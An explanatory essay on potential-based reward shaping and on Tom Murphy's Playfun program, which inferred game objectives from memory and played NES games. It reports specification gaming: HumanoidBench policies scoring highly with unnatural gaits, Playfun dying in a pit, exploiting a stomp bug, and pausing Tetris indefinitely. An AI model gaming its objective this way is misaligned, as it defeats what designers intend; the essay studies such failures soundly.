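Even standard benchmarks have base rewards like this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, a learner trains on it, and the language model then revises it. One of the test suites, HumanoidBench, scores a simulated humanoid robot with a built-in reward. On the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies got more than 75% of this reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two policies that the researchers wrote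 by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well. There were only two raters, but the hand-written policies show that the benchmark's reward is itself at fault. Adding potential-based shaping to that reward would leave hopping backwards as good a policy as before.

The other limits apply even when the base reward is right.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

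The theorem concerns which policy is best, but a learner may take a very long time to find that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, shaping affects learning in the same way as starting the table at different values.

Consider two learners that go through the same experiences. One starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with the estimate Φ(s) for every action in state s. In the three-state task with potentials of −2, −1 and 0, a goal worth 3 and γ = 0.9, they make these errors on their first trip to the goal:

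| Step | Error of the shaped learner | Error of the learner that starts at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | 1.1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.1 | 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1 |
| From 1 to the goal | 3 + 1.0 − 0 = 4.0 | 3 − (−1) = 4.0 |

Each learner changes its estimate by the error times the step size, so both make the same changes.

Wiewiora's proof shows by induction that this continues. Suppose that up to some point both tables have changed by the same amounts, and write D(s, a) for the change so far. When the learners next move from s to s′, the error of the shaped learner is

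r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max D(s′, a′) − D(s, a).

The error of the other learner is

r + γ max [Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − Φ(s) − D(s, a).

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can come out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Most learners choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, and adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the comparison, so the two learners behave identically.

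So the potential gives the learner a first guess, which experience then overwrites. Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial estimates describes the same method, and Wiewiora suggests setting those estimates directly when the states fit in a table. With continuous states, there may be no table to fill in, so a shaping reward can still be useful. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

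The equivalence also shows how a potential can do harm. If the starting values are too low, the first action the learner tries in a state soon looks better than the untried ones, and the learner may keep repeating it. Wiewiora notes that the time needed to find a goal can then grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Starting values that are too high encourage exploration, as in the balancing task, and without randomness the time then grows much more slowly.

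For the bicycle, using minus the distance to the goal in metres as the potential is equivalent to setting the initial values at the start of the ride to −1,000. If γ is 0.99, the true values there are between about −1 and 0, because a fall gives a reward of −1 and the goal is too far away to affect them noticeably. The potential would therefore have made the learner's mildly optimistic initial values extremely pessimistic.

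Adding a constant to the potential can help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how to choose the constant from the rewards and the initial estimates. If the bicycle's potential is 1,000 minus the distance, a step towards the goal at the start earns about 0.03 and a step away loses about 0.03, whereas without the constant both earn about 10. Halfway to the goal, however, a step in either direction loses about 5, so one constant does not give the right signs everywhere. Müller and Kudenko found this limitation to be general when the potential changes only slightly from one state to the next.

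### How much the choice of potential matters

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested several shaping rewards on a neural-network learner in a small grid world. The learner had to get through a single gap in a line of wall or lava, and it saw only the squares near it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. A third reward was a simple bonus for getting closer in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. The table shows the average success rate over the whole of training, where 1 would mean success from the beginning:

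| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 squares | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 squares | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Lava, 7 × 7 squares | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 squares | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |

All 20 runs with the simple bonus failed, and the learner looped as the bicycle had. The straight-line potential used the same distance information without causing this collapse, but it never clearly helped. The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task, where the unshaped learner mostly failed because it could not find the gap.

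The shortest-path potential did harm on the wall task with the smaller view, where three of the ten shaped runs never learned but every unshaped run did. In the failed runs, the learner collected more undiscounted reward by looping until time ran out (2.51 to 2.77) than by reaching the goal (2.11 to 2.14), because a negative potential gives a small reward at every step, even for standing still. Discounting cancels this advantage, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward might still mislead the learner. They added a constant to the potential that turned this reward into a small cost, but two of ten runs still failed, and they do not know why.

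### Episodes that end

In an endless discounted task, the first term of the telescoping sum γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) vanishes. If the episode ends after N steps, that term remains and depends on the final state.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, one step from a state whose potential is 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are:

| Final state | Base reward | Potential | Reward with shaping | Reward if final potentials are 0 |
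|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The learner should go to the second state, but shaping makes the first look far better. The same reversal happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but the sum then depends on the potential of the second-last state. If a run stops at a time limit, the state where it stops also counts as final for that run, but it can keep its usual potential in other runs. In games with several learners, the same leftover term may create a new equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change strategy.

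Setting the final potential to 0 can reward failure when the other potentials are negative. Suppose the bicycle is 1,000 metres from the goal, where its potential is −1,000, and it falls over. The fall ends the episode, so the potential jumps to 0 and the bicycle immediately receives 1,000 points of shaping reward, far more than the base penalty of 1. A bicycle that stays upright also collects 1,000 points in the long run, so falling is still not the best policy. But a learner discovers the reward for falling immediately, and it needs accurate estimates of future reward to discover that staying upright earns as much.

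Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw signs of this with the lava, which also ended the episode. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping and 29% with the shortest-path potential. They had not planned these comparisons, though they had predicted the direction from the formula.

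Adding 1,000 to the bicycle's potential would remove the reward for falling at the start, but it would also add a penalty of almost 1,000 points to the last step to the goal. That penalty would discourage the learner from reaching the goal until its estimates took account of the points it had gained on the way.

### Potentials for actions and potentials that change

Designers often have advice about actions, such as "steer left here", which a potential for states cannot express directly. Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method in 2003 by giving each pair of state and action a potential. The shaping reward in their "look-ahead" version is

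F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the learner takes next. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) also describes a "look-back" version, which compares the current pair with the previous one.

This reward lowers the value of each action by its own potential, so the learner has to add the potentials back before it compares actions. For example, suppose turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 4, and the designer correctly favours left by giving it a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 2 and 4, so a learner that picks the higher one wrongly turns right. Adding the potentials back restores the values to 5 and 4.

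Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during learning. The shaping reward for a step is then γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), with each state's potential taken at the time the learner arrives there. The value added on arrival is the same one subtracted on departure, so the sum still telescopes. If the designer used the latest potential on departure, the learner could gain extra reward from the change. Ignoring discounting, if a state's potential fell from 5 to 2 while the learner was in it, the learner would gain 5 on arrival and lose only 2 on departure.

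Keeping the versions matched is harder in modern systems because many learners store past steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma points out that Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not by itself cover rewards recalculated for these old steps with a newer potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the theorem to keep improving a potential throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on how much text a language model still has to write, and recommends keeping it fixed because the standard guarantee does not directly apply to a potential that changes along with the policy. These positions are compatible, because a changing potential is safe if the program pairs the versions correctly, and keeping the potential fixed removes the need to check.

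### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to save designers from having to find a potential. Their method accepts any extra reward as advice, such as 1 point for each move right or down, and learns a potential from it while the main learner is training. The potential is an estimate of the future advice rewards for each state and action, with their signs reversed. Once the estimates are accurate, the shaping reward equals the original advice on average. They argued that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at 0, because there would be nothing to add back when choosing actions.

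Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that this argument is wrong. The telescoping sum from the start of training leaves only the initial potential, which is 0. But a learner choosing an action later in training considers only the rewards from that moment on, and their sum leaves the potential at that moment, which is no longer 0 and differs between actions.

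The method aims to make the shaping reward equal the advice on average. If it succeeds, the learner compares actions by base reward plus advice, as it would if the designer had added the advice to the reward. This can bring back the incentive for a reward cycle. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the faster learning in the grid world, but the advice there was good, so the experiment did not test whether the method would protect a learner from bad advice.

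They repaired the method with a correction term, but the repaired version no longer learned faster from good advice. Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. It biases the choice of actions towards the advice at first, then gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, PIES sped up learning with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading advice. The designer must choose how quickly the bias fades, but a poor choice cannot change the task.

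### Which results each reward change preserves

Ng, Harada and Russell looked for reward changes that preserve the best policies in every task. People also use rewards for other purposes, such as predicting what an imperfect person will do or learning what they want from their choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes are harmless for each purpose when the environment is fixed. Apart from changes to steps that can never happen, some of their results are:

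| What has to stay the same | Harmless reward changes |
|---|---|
| The exact value of every action | Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| A policy that takes better actions more often, but not always | The same, and potential-based shaping |
| The set of best policies | All of these, and any other change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
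| A person's noisy choices between whole runs | Potential-based shaping, if all starting states have the same potential |
| A person's noisy choices between parts of runs | None |

The last row matters for systems that learn a reward from people's comparisons of short clips. In the three-state task, a clip of the learner moving from distance 2 to distance 1 and a clip of the reverse move both earn a base reward of 0. With potential-based shaping, the first earns 1.1 and the second −0.8. Both rewards have the same best policy, but a person who judged clips by the shaped reward would usually prefer the first, while one who judged by the base reward would have no preference.

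A change to the reward that is harmless in one environment may not be harmless in another. Adding 1 point for heads and subtracting 1 for tails is harmless with a fair coin, but if the coin in a new environment lands heads 90% of the time, the change adds 0.8 points per toss on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from data that cannot reveal such changes may be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment behaves differently. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its terms cancel along every sequence of states, however likely that sequence is. This is an advantage for robots that train in a simulator and then work in the physical world.

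### A running robot

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used small tasks such as grid worlds. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, with the learner controlling ten leg joints. The base reward was mainly for running and turning at the commanded speeds, with penalties for jerky movements, high forces and falls. The researchers then added three rewards for keeping the body upright, keeping it about 0.6 metres high, and keeping the legs symmetrical. In the direct version, the robot received these rewards at every step for having a good posture. In the potential-based version, it received them only for improving its posture and lost them when its posture got worse.

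They ran each version ten times, along with a version without hints, and compared them by base reward alone. All three reached similar scores, though potential-based shaping was slightly faster and ended slightly higher. It was also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without hints.

The two methods differed more when the weight of each hint ranged from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the weight. With direct shaping, a large weight made the robot pursue the hint at the expense of running, especially when the hint was to stay upright, since a running body leans and sways. Even at normal weights, the robot averaged a height of 0.596 metres with direct shaping, close to the suggested 0.6, and 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping.

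Without hints, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards, which probably helped it avoid falling early in training but made it fall in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. Potential-based shaping cannot change which gait is optimal, so it must have helped the learner get past a poor solution.

Strictly speaking, the guarantee did not apply to this experiment. Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula because training was unstable with it. The rest of the learning method used a γ of 0.99, so leaving it out of the formula added 1% of the potential to the reward at every step. With the weights they used, the robot was in effect also receiving the direct rewards, at 1/500 to 1/100 of their strength in the direct version. An error this small could easily be worth accepting for more stable training, and it would also explain why the results were fairly insensitive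 to the weights.

### Rewards in driving research

The theorem is useful only to designers who keep the base reward and the hints separate. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on learning to drive, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They judged that 13 clearly included shaping and another 2 arguably did. The shaping rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight.

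These are usually signs of good driving, but each can conflict with it. For example, the lane-change penalty in one of the papers discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Potential-based shaping could make some of these hints safe, but only after the designer had decided what the car should ultimately achieve and how to weigh a faster trip against a higher risk of collision.

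Knox and colleagues point out that a designer may see that shaping speeds up the car's learning and not realize that it has also lowered the best performance the car can reach. They recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting results with and without the shaping reward. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), driving researchers were still paying too little attention to reward design three years later.

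### Shaping with language models

Researchers now also use language models to write rewards for other learners. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one such system, Eureka. In one round, a language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The arm succeeded in 89% of attempts with the best reward and in none with the worst. Eureka kept the best reward and had the language model revise it. Testing rewards this way can catch those that fail outright, but it catches exploitation only if the test measures what the designer wants.

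Such rewards need not be potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and warns that a bonus the learner can collect at every step may encourage it to delay finishing. Having the language model supply a potential instead would prevent this but would not ensure faster learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes this approach, but its pilot experiment ran without shaping, so it provides no evidence of a benefit.

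Potentials are also used to train language models. On long tasks, these models are often rewarded only for the final answer, so credit assignment is a problem here too. *TACO* (2026), a method for models that use tools, credits a tool call according to how much a measure of likely success rises after it. This is a difference of potentials with γ = 1. But the training method then rescales rewards by comparing groups of attempts, and the measure of success is only approximate, so the paper treats the theorem as support for the form of the reward and does not claim that it covers the whole system. *PGPO* (2026) uses the idea more loosely, estimating potentials from groups of attempts and assigning credit by their differences.

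The problem with final states also appears in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), which uses a rating of the model's reasoning as a potential. The potential is 0 at the question and equals the rating at the finished response, so the shaping rewards for a response add up to its rating. The paper presents this as preserving the best policy, but by Grześ's analysis it need not. Two equally correct responses rated 0.2 and 0.4 tie under the base reward, but only the second is best after shaping. The designers may want better reasoning to win, but then the rating is part of the task and does more than speed up learning.

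In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the base reward is uncertain. A reward model trained on people's judgements of responses scores what the language model writes. Bahrpeyma classes this as replacing the task's reward, so the theorem doesn't cover it. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping reward to the reward model's score and cites the potential-based condition. If the condition holds, shaping doesn't change the best policy for the reward model's score, and that policy still produces any responses that the reward model rates too highly.

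## How Playfun inferred what counts as winning from a recorded game

Playfun got its score from a recording of one person playing a game for a minute or so, whereas a reward model gets its score from people's judgements of responses. Tom Murphy did not give it any information about the rules, what the screen showed or what the player was trying to achieve.

Murphy presented the program on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University. The Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (2013) lists his paper in a track on time travel, space travel and children's games. But the program is real. Murphy says so in the paper, and the reporter of Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* had found no source calling it a prank. Murphy also released the code, so others could run it.

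### From button presses to memory

Each of the Nintendo console's 2,048 bytes of memory holds a number from 0 to 255. Memory is limited, so games usually keep each important value in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., for example, one byte always holds Mario's remaining lives, another the current world and another the level.

The recording contains only the buttons the player pressed at each frame. The simulated console always responds to the same presses in the same way, so Learnfun, the half of the system that analyzes the recording, can replay them and read all 2,048 bytes of memory at every frame. A few thousand frames of simple play are enough, according to *Learnfun & Playfun* (Tom 7, 2013), the instructions Murphy published under his nickname. The Mario recording had 4,000 frames, or about 67 seconds. Learnfun skips everything before the first button press, when the memory may still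 contain start-up values.

Murphy assumed only that winning makes some value in memory go up, so Learnfun has to identify which bytes to track. These could hold the score, Mario's position, the number of lives or the level number.

### Comparing two memories

Even in Super Mario Bros., no single byte records how far the player has got. The game identifies each level by a world number and a level number, so the level byte falls from 4 to 1 when the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1.

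Murphy solved this by comparing the two bytes the way a dictionary compares words. The world comes first, and the level matters only if the worlds are the same, so 2-1 ranks above 1-4. In general, this kind of ordering, called lexicographic, is a list of memory locations in order of importance. To compare two memories, the program finds the first location on the list where they differ and ranks the memory with the larger value there higher.

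The same rule works for a score too large for one byte, if the most significant byte comes first. An ordering can also combine unrelated values, such as the world, the number of lives and part of the score.

However, an ordering compares byte values without regard to what they mean. A glitch in Super Mario Bros. leaves the number 36 in the world byte, and the game builds a level out of unrelated data. An ordering that starts with the world byte would rank this level above every real one. Murphy does not report that Playfun ever found the glitch.

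### Building an ordering

Murphy calls an ordering valid for a series of memories if no memory in the series ranks below the one before it. A valid ordering is tight if every byte on its list decides at least one comparison between neighbouring memories, which excludes bytes that never change. It is maximal if adding any other byte to the end of the list would break these rules.

Learnfun starts with an empty list and adds one byte at a time. At each step, it compares only the neighbouring memory snapshots that the current list ranks as equal, because the list already orders the others. A byte qualifies if its value never decreases from one of these snapshots to the next and increases at least once. Learnfun adds one qualifying byte at random and repeats the process until no byte qualifies.

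Here is an invented recording with five memories and three bytes:

| Memory | World | Level | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 80 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 70 |

Only the world byte can go first, because the level falls from 4 to 1 at the end and the position falls from 90 to 5 when Mario starts a new level. Once the world is on the list, the step from memory 4 to memory 5 no longer matters. The level never falls in the remaining steps and rises once, so it goes second. The position can't go second because it falls between memories 2 and 3. Once the level is on the list, that step no longer matters either, and the position only rises in the two steps that are left, from 80 to 90 and from 5 to 20, so it goes third. The finished ordering is world, level, position, which is how a person would describe progress in the game.

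A real recording usually offers many choices at each stage, so repeated runs can produce different orderings, some much less sensible than others. For example, a counter that rose at every step could come first, which would complete the ordering because no ties would remain for other bytes to break.

### Why one ordering is not enough

A byte can be a good sign of progress even if it sometimes falls. Mario sometimes has to walk left to get around an obstacle, and after one such detour his position can't be the first byte in an ordering that fits the whole recording. An ordering that does fit may be nearly useless, for example if it contains only the high byte of a score and that byte rises only once.

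Learnfun therefore builds many orderings from different parts of the recording. Murphy plotted how several kinds behaved over the 4,000 frames of Mario:

| Frames used | Orderings | Behaviour over the whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | Never fall, but stay flat for long stretches |
| Each tenth separately | 3 per tenth | Mostly rise, but many drop to their minimum when Mario reaches World 1-2 |
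| Every 100th, with different starting frames | 10 in the plot | Rise well overall, but with a lot of short-term noise |

The program also uses frames 250 and 1,000 apart, to find values that grow slowly. Murphy thought the orderings from every 100th frame looked best. He chose all these numbers by looking at graphs, before seeing how well the program played.

One ordering for the whole recording used 43 bytes, and its smooth rises came during the changes between levels, when the game ignores the buttons. All the others that Murphy generated this way seemed to follow the same curve, although they used different bytes, and he did not know why. If they also agree during play, the 50 orderings count the same signal 50 times, much as near-copies of a Eurisko rule raised a task's priority by all requesting it.

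Using only part of the recording can also produce a misleading ordering. In the invented example, memories 3 to 5 have positions of 5, 20 and 70. If Learnfun used only these three, it could choose an ordering based on position alone. Over the whole recording, this ordering would count the start of a new level as a large step backwards.

### Weights and the bug in them

To limit the influence of poor orderings, Learnfun tests each one on the whole recording. It lists every distinct combination of values that the ordering's bytes take and sorts the list from lowest to highest. The value fraction of a memory is the share of the list that ranks below it, so it ranges from 0 at the lowest point in the recording to nearly 1 at the highest.

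Murphy defined an ordering's weight as the sum of the changes in its value fraction from each memory to the next:

(V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) + (V₄ − V₃) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁).

The terms in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the weight is the final value fraction minus the first, Vₙ − V₁. If the result is negative, Learnfun sets the weight to 0, so the ordering has no further effect.

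The bug that gave orderings credit for starting high was that Murphy's original code began the sum one step too early. It treated the value fraction before the first memory as 0, which added V₁ to the total and left a weight of Vₙ alone. The last two columns show the difference for three orderings that Learnfun could find in parts of the invented recording:

| Ordering | Value fractions of memories 1 to 5 | Correct weight | Weight with the bug |
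|---|---|---|---|
| World, level, position | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| World | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position | 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0 (from −0.2) | 0.4 |

The position ordering ends lower than it began, so it should have no influence, but the bug gives it half as much influence as the best ordering.

The corrected weight is still a crude measure. Everything between the first and last states cancels out of the sum, which is useful in shaping, but here it gives an ordering that climbs steadily the same weight as one that swings up and down between the same end points. Murphy suggested measuring how far each ordering strays from a straight line. He also doubted whether Learnfun should remove repeated values from its list, because removing them hides how long an ordering stays flat. The world ordering in the table gets a weight of 0.5 for a single rise.

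A high weight also shows only that something rose during the recording, and many things rise with time. Robotics researchers still have this problem. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour, several of which learn from recordings by assuming that later frames are closer to success. They accept this assumption for successful demonstrations, but point out that any score that rises with time would pass a common test, which checks whether later frames of a demonstration score higher. When they tested 27 scoring models on videos of real robots, the moment-by-moment scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the state of the task.

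### Searching for button presses

Once Learnfun had produced the weighted orderings, Playfun had to find button presses that made them rise. Trying every combination of buttons for one frame had left Mario twitching on the spot, so Murphy cut the player's recorded presses into sequences of ten frames, or a sixth of a second, which he called motifs. Playfun searched using these motifs, and the more often one appeared in the recording, the more likely Playfun was to use it. Using recorded sequences ruled out most of the combinations that no player would press, such as left and right together.

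Choosing the best single sequence at each step was still too short-sighted. To clear a tall pipe, the player has to hold the jump button for 40 to 50 frames, which takes four or five sequences in a row. By the time Mario is about to hit an enemy or fall into a pit, it may also be too late to save him.

Murphy's answer was to keep 40 possible futures, each a series of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames, or up to about 13 seconds. Playfun fills them with randomly chosen sequences at first, and then repeats the following steps:

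1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move, adding random sequences if some of the candidates are the same.
2. It plays each candidate on the simulated console, and then tries all 40 futures from the position that results.
3. It uses the orderings to compare the memory at the end of each trial with the memory at the start. It commits to the candidate with the highest score.
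4. It drops the five worst futures, replaces seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and extends any that have become too short.

Between trials, Playfun restores a saved copy of the console's complete state, which is the "time travel" in the title of Murphy's paper. Since the console is deterministic, a sequence of inputs that worked once will work again from the same state.

A candidate earns its score from the futures in which the orderings rise, and bad futures do not count against it. An early version also factored in the worst outcome, which helped Mario avoid enemies but made him hesitate in front of pits. Murphy later decided this was wrong because Playfun controls the buttons and never has to follow a bad future when it has a better one. Bad outcomes do lower a future's own score, which is the sum of its results over all the candidates, so a future scores well if it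 works after many different moves.

The longest futures have to extend past Mario's death because little changes in memory at the moment he dies, and the orderings show a loss only when the game moves him back to an earlier point. Murphy disliked having to set the maximum length by hand, since the right value depends on the game.

Playfun tries each of 40 candidates with each of 40 futures, which makes 1,600 trials for every ten frames of play. If the futures average 425 frames, it simulates about three hours of game time to choose the next sixth of a second, though reusing earlier results saves some work. On a fast desktop computer in 2013, an hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

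Murphy also added backtracking, in which Playfun periodically returns to a position several hundred frames back and searches for a better way to play from there. It tries random presses, swaps opposite buttons such as left and right, leaves out some presses, or cuts whole stretches. It accepts a new route only if the orderings rise more than they fall along it, do at least as well as on the old route, and rank the new end position above the old one. But backtracking judges every route by the same orderings and weights, so it cannot correct a bad objective.

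### The coin ledge in Super Mario Bros.

Murphy developed Playfun on Super Mario Bros. and spent about six weekends on one place in World 1-2, where Mario has to pass under a low overhang while enemies come out of it. Above the path is a dead-end ledge with four coins. Playfun usually sent Mario up for the coins, because they added to the score, and then left him jumping against the wall until time ran out. To continue, he would have had to turn around and drop back down towards the enemies.

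Murphy had added backtracking for this situation, but neither that nor more computation helped. In one run with 50 futures, the program used about a thousand hours of processor time on the game. Mario took the coins, ran out of time, lost all his lives, started again and got stuck in the same place.

Murphy noticed the weighting bug on a plane. After he fixed it, Mario collected the coins and jumped down again almost at once, then completed the level on the first attempt. Murphy had been tuning the search, but he now thought a simpler search might be enough if the orderings and weights were better.

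The program collected points at the coin ledge and ignored the rest of the level. The main cause seems to have been a malfunction in the weights, since the coins were still worth points after the fix. Someone who had only watched the game could easily have seen this as reward exploitation and blamed the decision to count the score as progress.

With the corrected weights, Playfun completed World 1-1 every time and World 1-2 in each of about three attempts. Because of a bug, the game treats any contact with an enemy while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. Playfun used this to bounce off an enemy overhead and reach a platform.

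Playfun did badly on World 1-3. On the first run after the fix, Mario jumped into an easy pit at the start. Murphy's explanation is that the objective ignored the number of lives, so dying only set Mario back the small distance to the restart point, while the other futures the search considered made little progress. If he is right, the pit is a better example of exploitation than the ledge, because the search chose death when the score hardly penalized it.

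In a 2013 forum discussion titled *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, one participant said that an older program called BisqBot had got several worlds into Mario. Patashu pointed out in reply that BisqBot's author had to specify that moving right and collecting power-ups were good and that dying was bad. Playfun did worse at Mario, but it could try other games without new instructions.

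### Pac-Man and Karate Kid

For the other games, Murphy used the settings he had tuned for Mario and supplied a brief recording of his own play. The results are therefore some evidence of how general the method is, though they come from very few runs. The program did well at Hudson's Adventure Island, another game about running to the right, and completed several levels.

In Pac-Man, the objective was about right, because the score rises whenever Pac-Man eats a dot. The program avoided the ghosts well and sometimes steered Pac-Man straight at them, because in its simulated futures they turned away in time. But it left nearby dots uneaten and moved him back and forth in empty corridors. Eventually the remaining dots were so far away that none of the 40 futures reached one. With nothing to gain in any of them, the program let Pac-Man run into the ghosts, and he died on the first level with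 13 dots left. The search was at fault, and longer or better futures might have prevented the death. Murphy thinks a good planner could probably complete the game with the score as its only objective.

Learnfun's assumption about winning failed in The Karate Kid. The game begins with a karate tournament in which the player wins a fight by reducing the opponent's health, and Learnfun cannot express the goal of making a byte go down. Playfun used up its strongest kicks on the weakest opponents, threw punches with nobody nearby and sometimes faced the wrong way. It did reach the final fight, which was further than Murphy had got in his recording of 1,644 frames, and once brought both fighters to zero health simultaneously. The game awards ties to the computer's fighter, so this ended the tournament.

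Murphy proposed giving each byte in an ordering its own direction, so that a fall in an opponent's health could count as progress. He warned that this would make it too easy to explain a short recording. For example, the player usually loses some health in a fight too, and if the player's health only fell in the recording, Learnfun could just as well infer that losing it was part of winning. Counting only increases as progress misses some goals but also excludes many false ones.

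### Search without reinforcement learning

Playfun is a search program with an inferred objective function and does not use reinforcement learning. In *Automated Game Design Learning*, Osborn, Summerville and Mateas (2017) call the half that plays the game a heuristic search.

The bicycle learner improved its estimates of future reward over thousands of trials and could then use them to ride. Playfun has no such estimates and no policy. It has to simulate the game again to choose each move, so it can play only on a console whose state it can save and restore. The closest it comes to learning by trial and error is making a button sequence more likely after it seems to have helped and less likely after it seems to have done harm.

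Playfun has no base reward besides the orderings, so potential-based shaping has no separate reward whose optimal policies it could preserve. If the orderings are wrong, nothing else in the program specifies the task.

An objective inferred from recorded play can also serve as a reward for a learner. In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put shuffled frames from recorded games back in order. They shuffled the frames so that the model could not rank them by the order in which it received them. A second model then learned to play two Game Boy games, Catrap and Kirby, by reinforcement learning. Its only reward was how well the first model's ranking of frames from its recent play matched their actual order.

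Unlike Playfun, which reads the game's memory, this system uses the screen as input and learns a policy that can choose moves without simulating futures. But its measure of progress still depends on the recordings it was trained on. After training on the first level of Catrap, the ranking model's order correlated at 0.90 with the true order on that level, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the third level, the correlation was −0.12, slightly worse than chance.

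## Why Playfun paused Tetris and left it paused

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a well ten columns wide and twenty rows high. The player turns and slides each piece as it falls. A completed row disappears, and the game ends when the stack leaves no room for another piece.

Murphy ran Playfun on Nintendo's version of Tetris. Playfun took several seconds to begin playing because it kept entering the opening menus and backing out to the title screen. Murphy judged that it then placed pieces worse than at random. Its play looked slightly more like Tetris when the well was nearly full, but it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, Playfun paused it and did not resume.

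That is what Murphy observed. His explanations are mostly guesses, marked with words such as "probably", and he did not test them for Tetris.

### Why it stacked the pieces so badly

Murphy suspected that each placed piece earned a few points. Playfun would have counted those points as progress, which would have given it a reason to place pieces quickly but not to fit them together. He based this on a graph of the Tetris orderings over his own recording. Many of the orderings jumped at what he took to be the moments when pieces landed. In some, every jump was upward, which suggested that those orderings included the score.

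According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, landing a piece without completing a line earns no points in itself, but the player can earn roughly one point per row by holding Down to make the piece fall faster. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, which works through the game's code, adds that these points count only if the player is still holding Down when the piece locks into place. Quick stacking therefore raised Playfun's score only when it held Down until the piece locked.

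The orderings may also have been based on piece counts. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map* lists a byte that counts the pieces since the console was switched on, and separate counters for the seven shapes. The overall count goes up with every new piece, whether or not the player has scored, so an ordering based on it would jump at about the same moments as the ones in Murphy's graph. Murphy does not list the bytes in his Tetris orderings, so either explanation is possible. In both cases, Playfun would have had a reason to get rid of each piece quickly.

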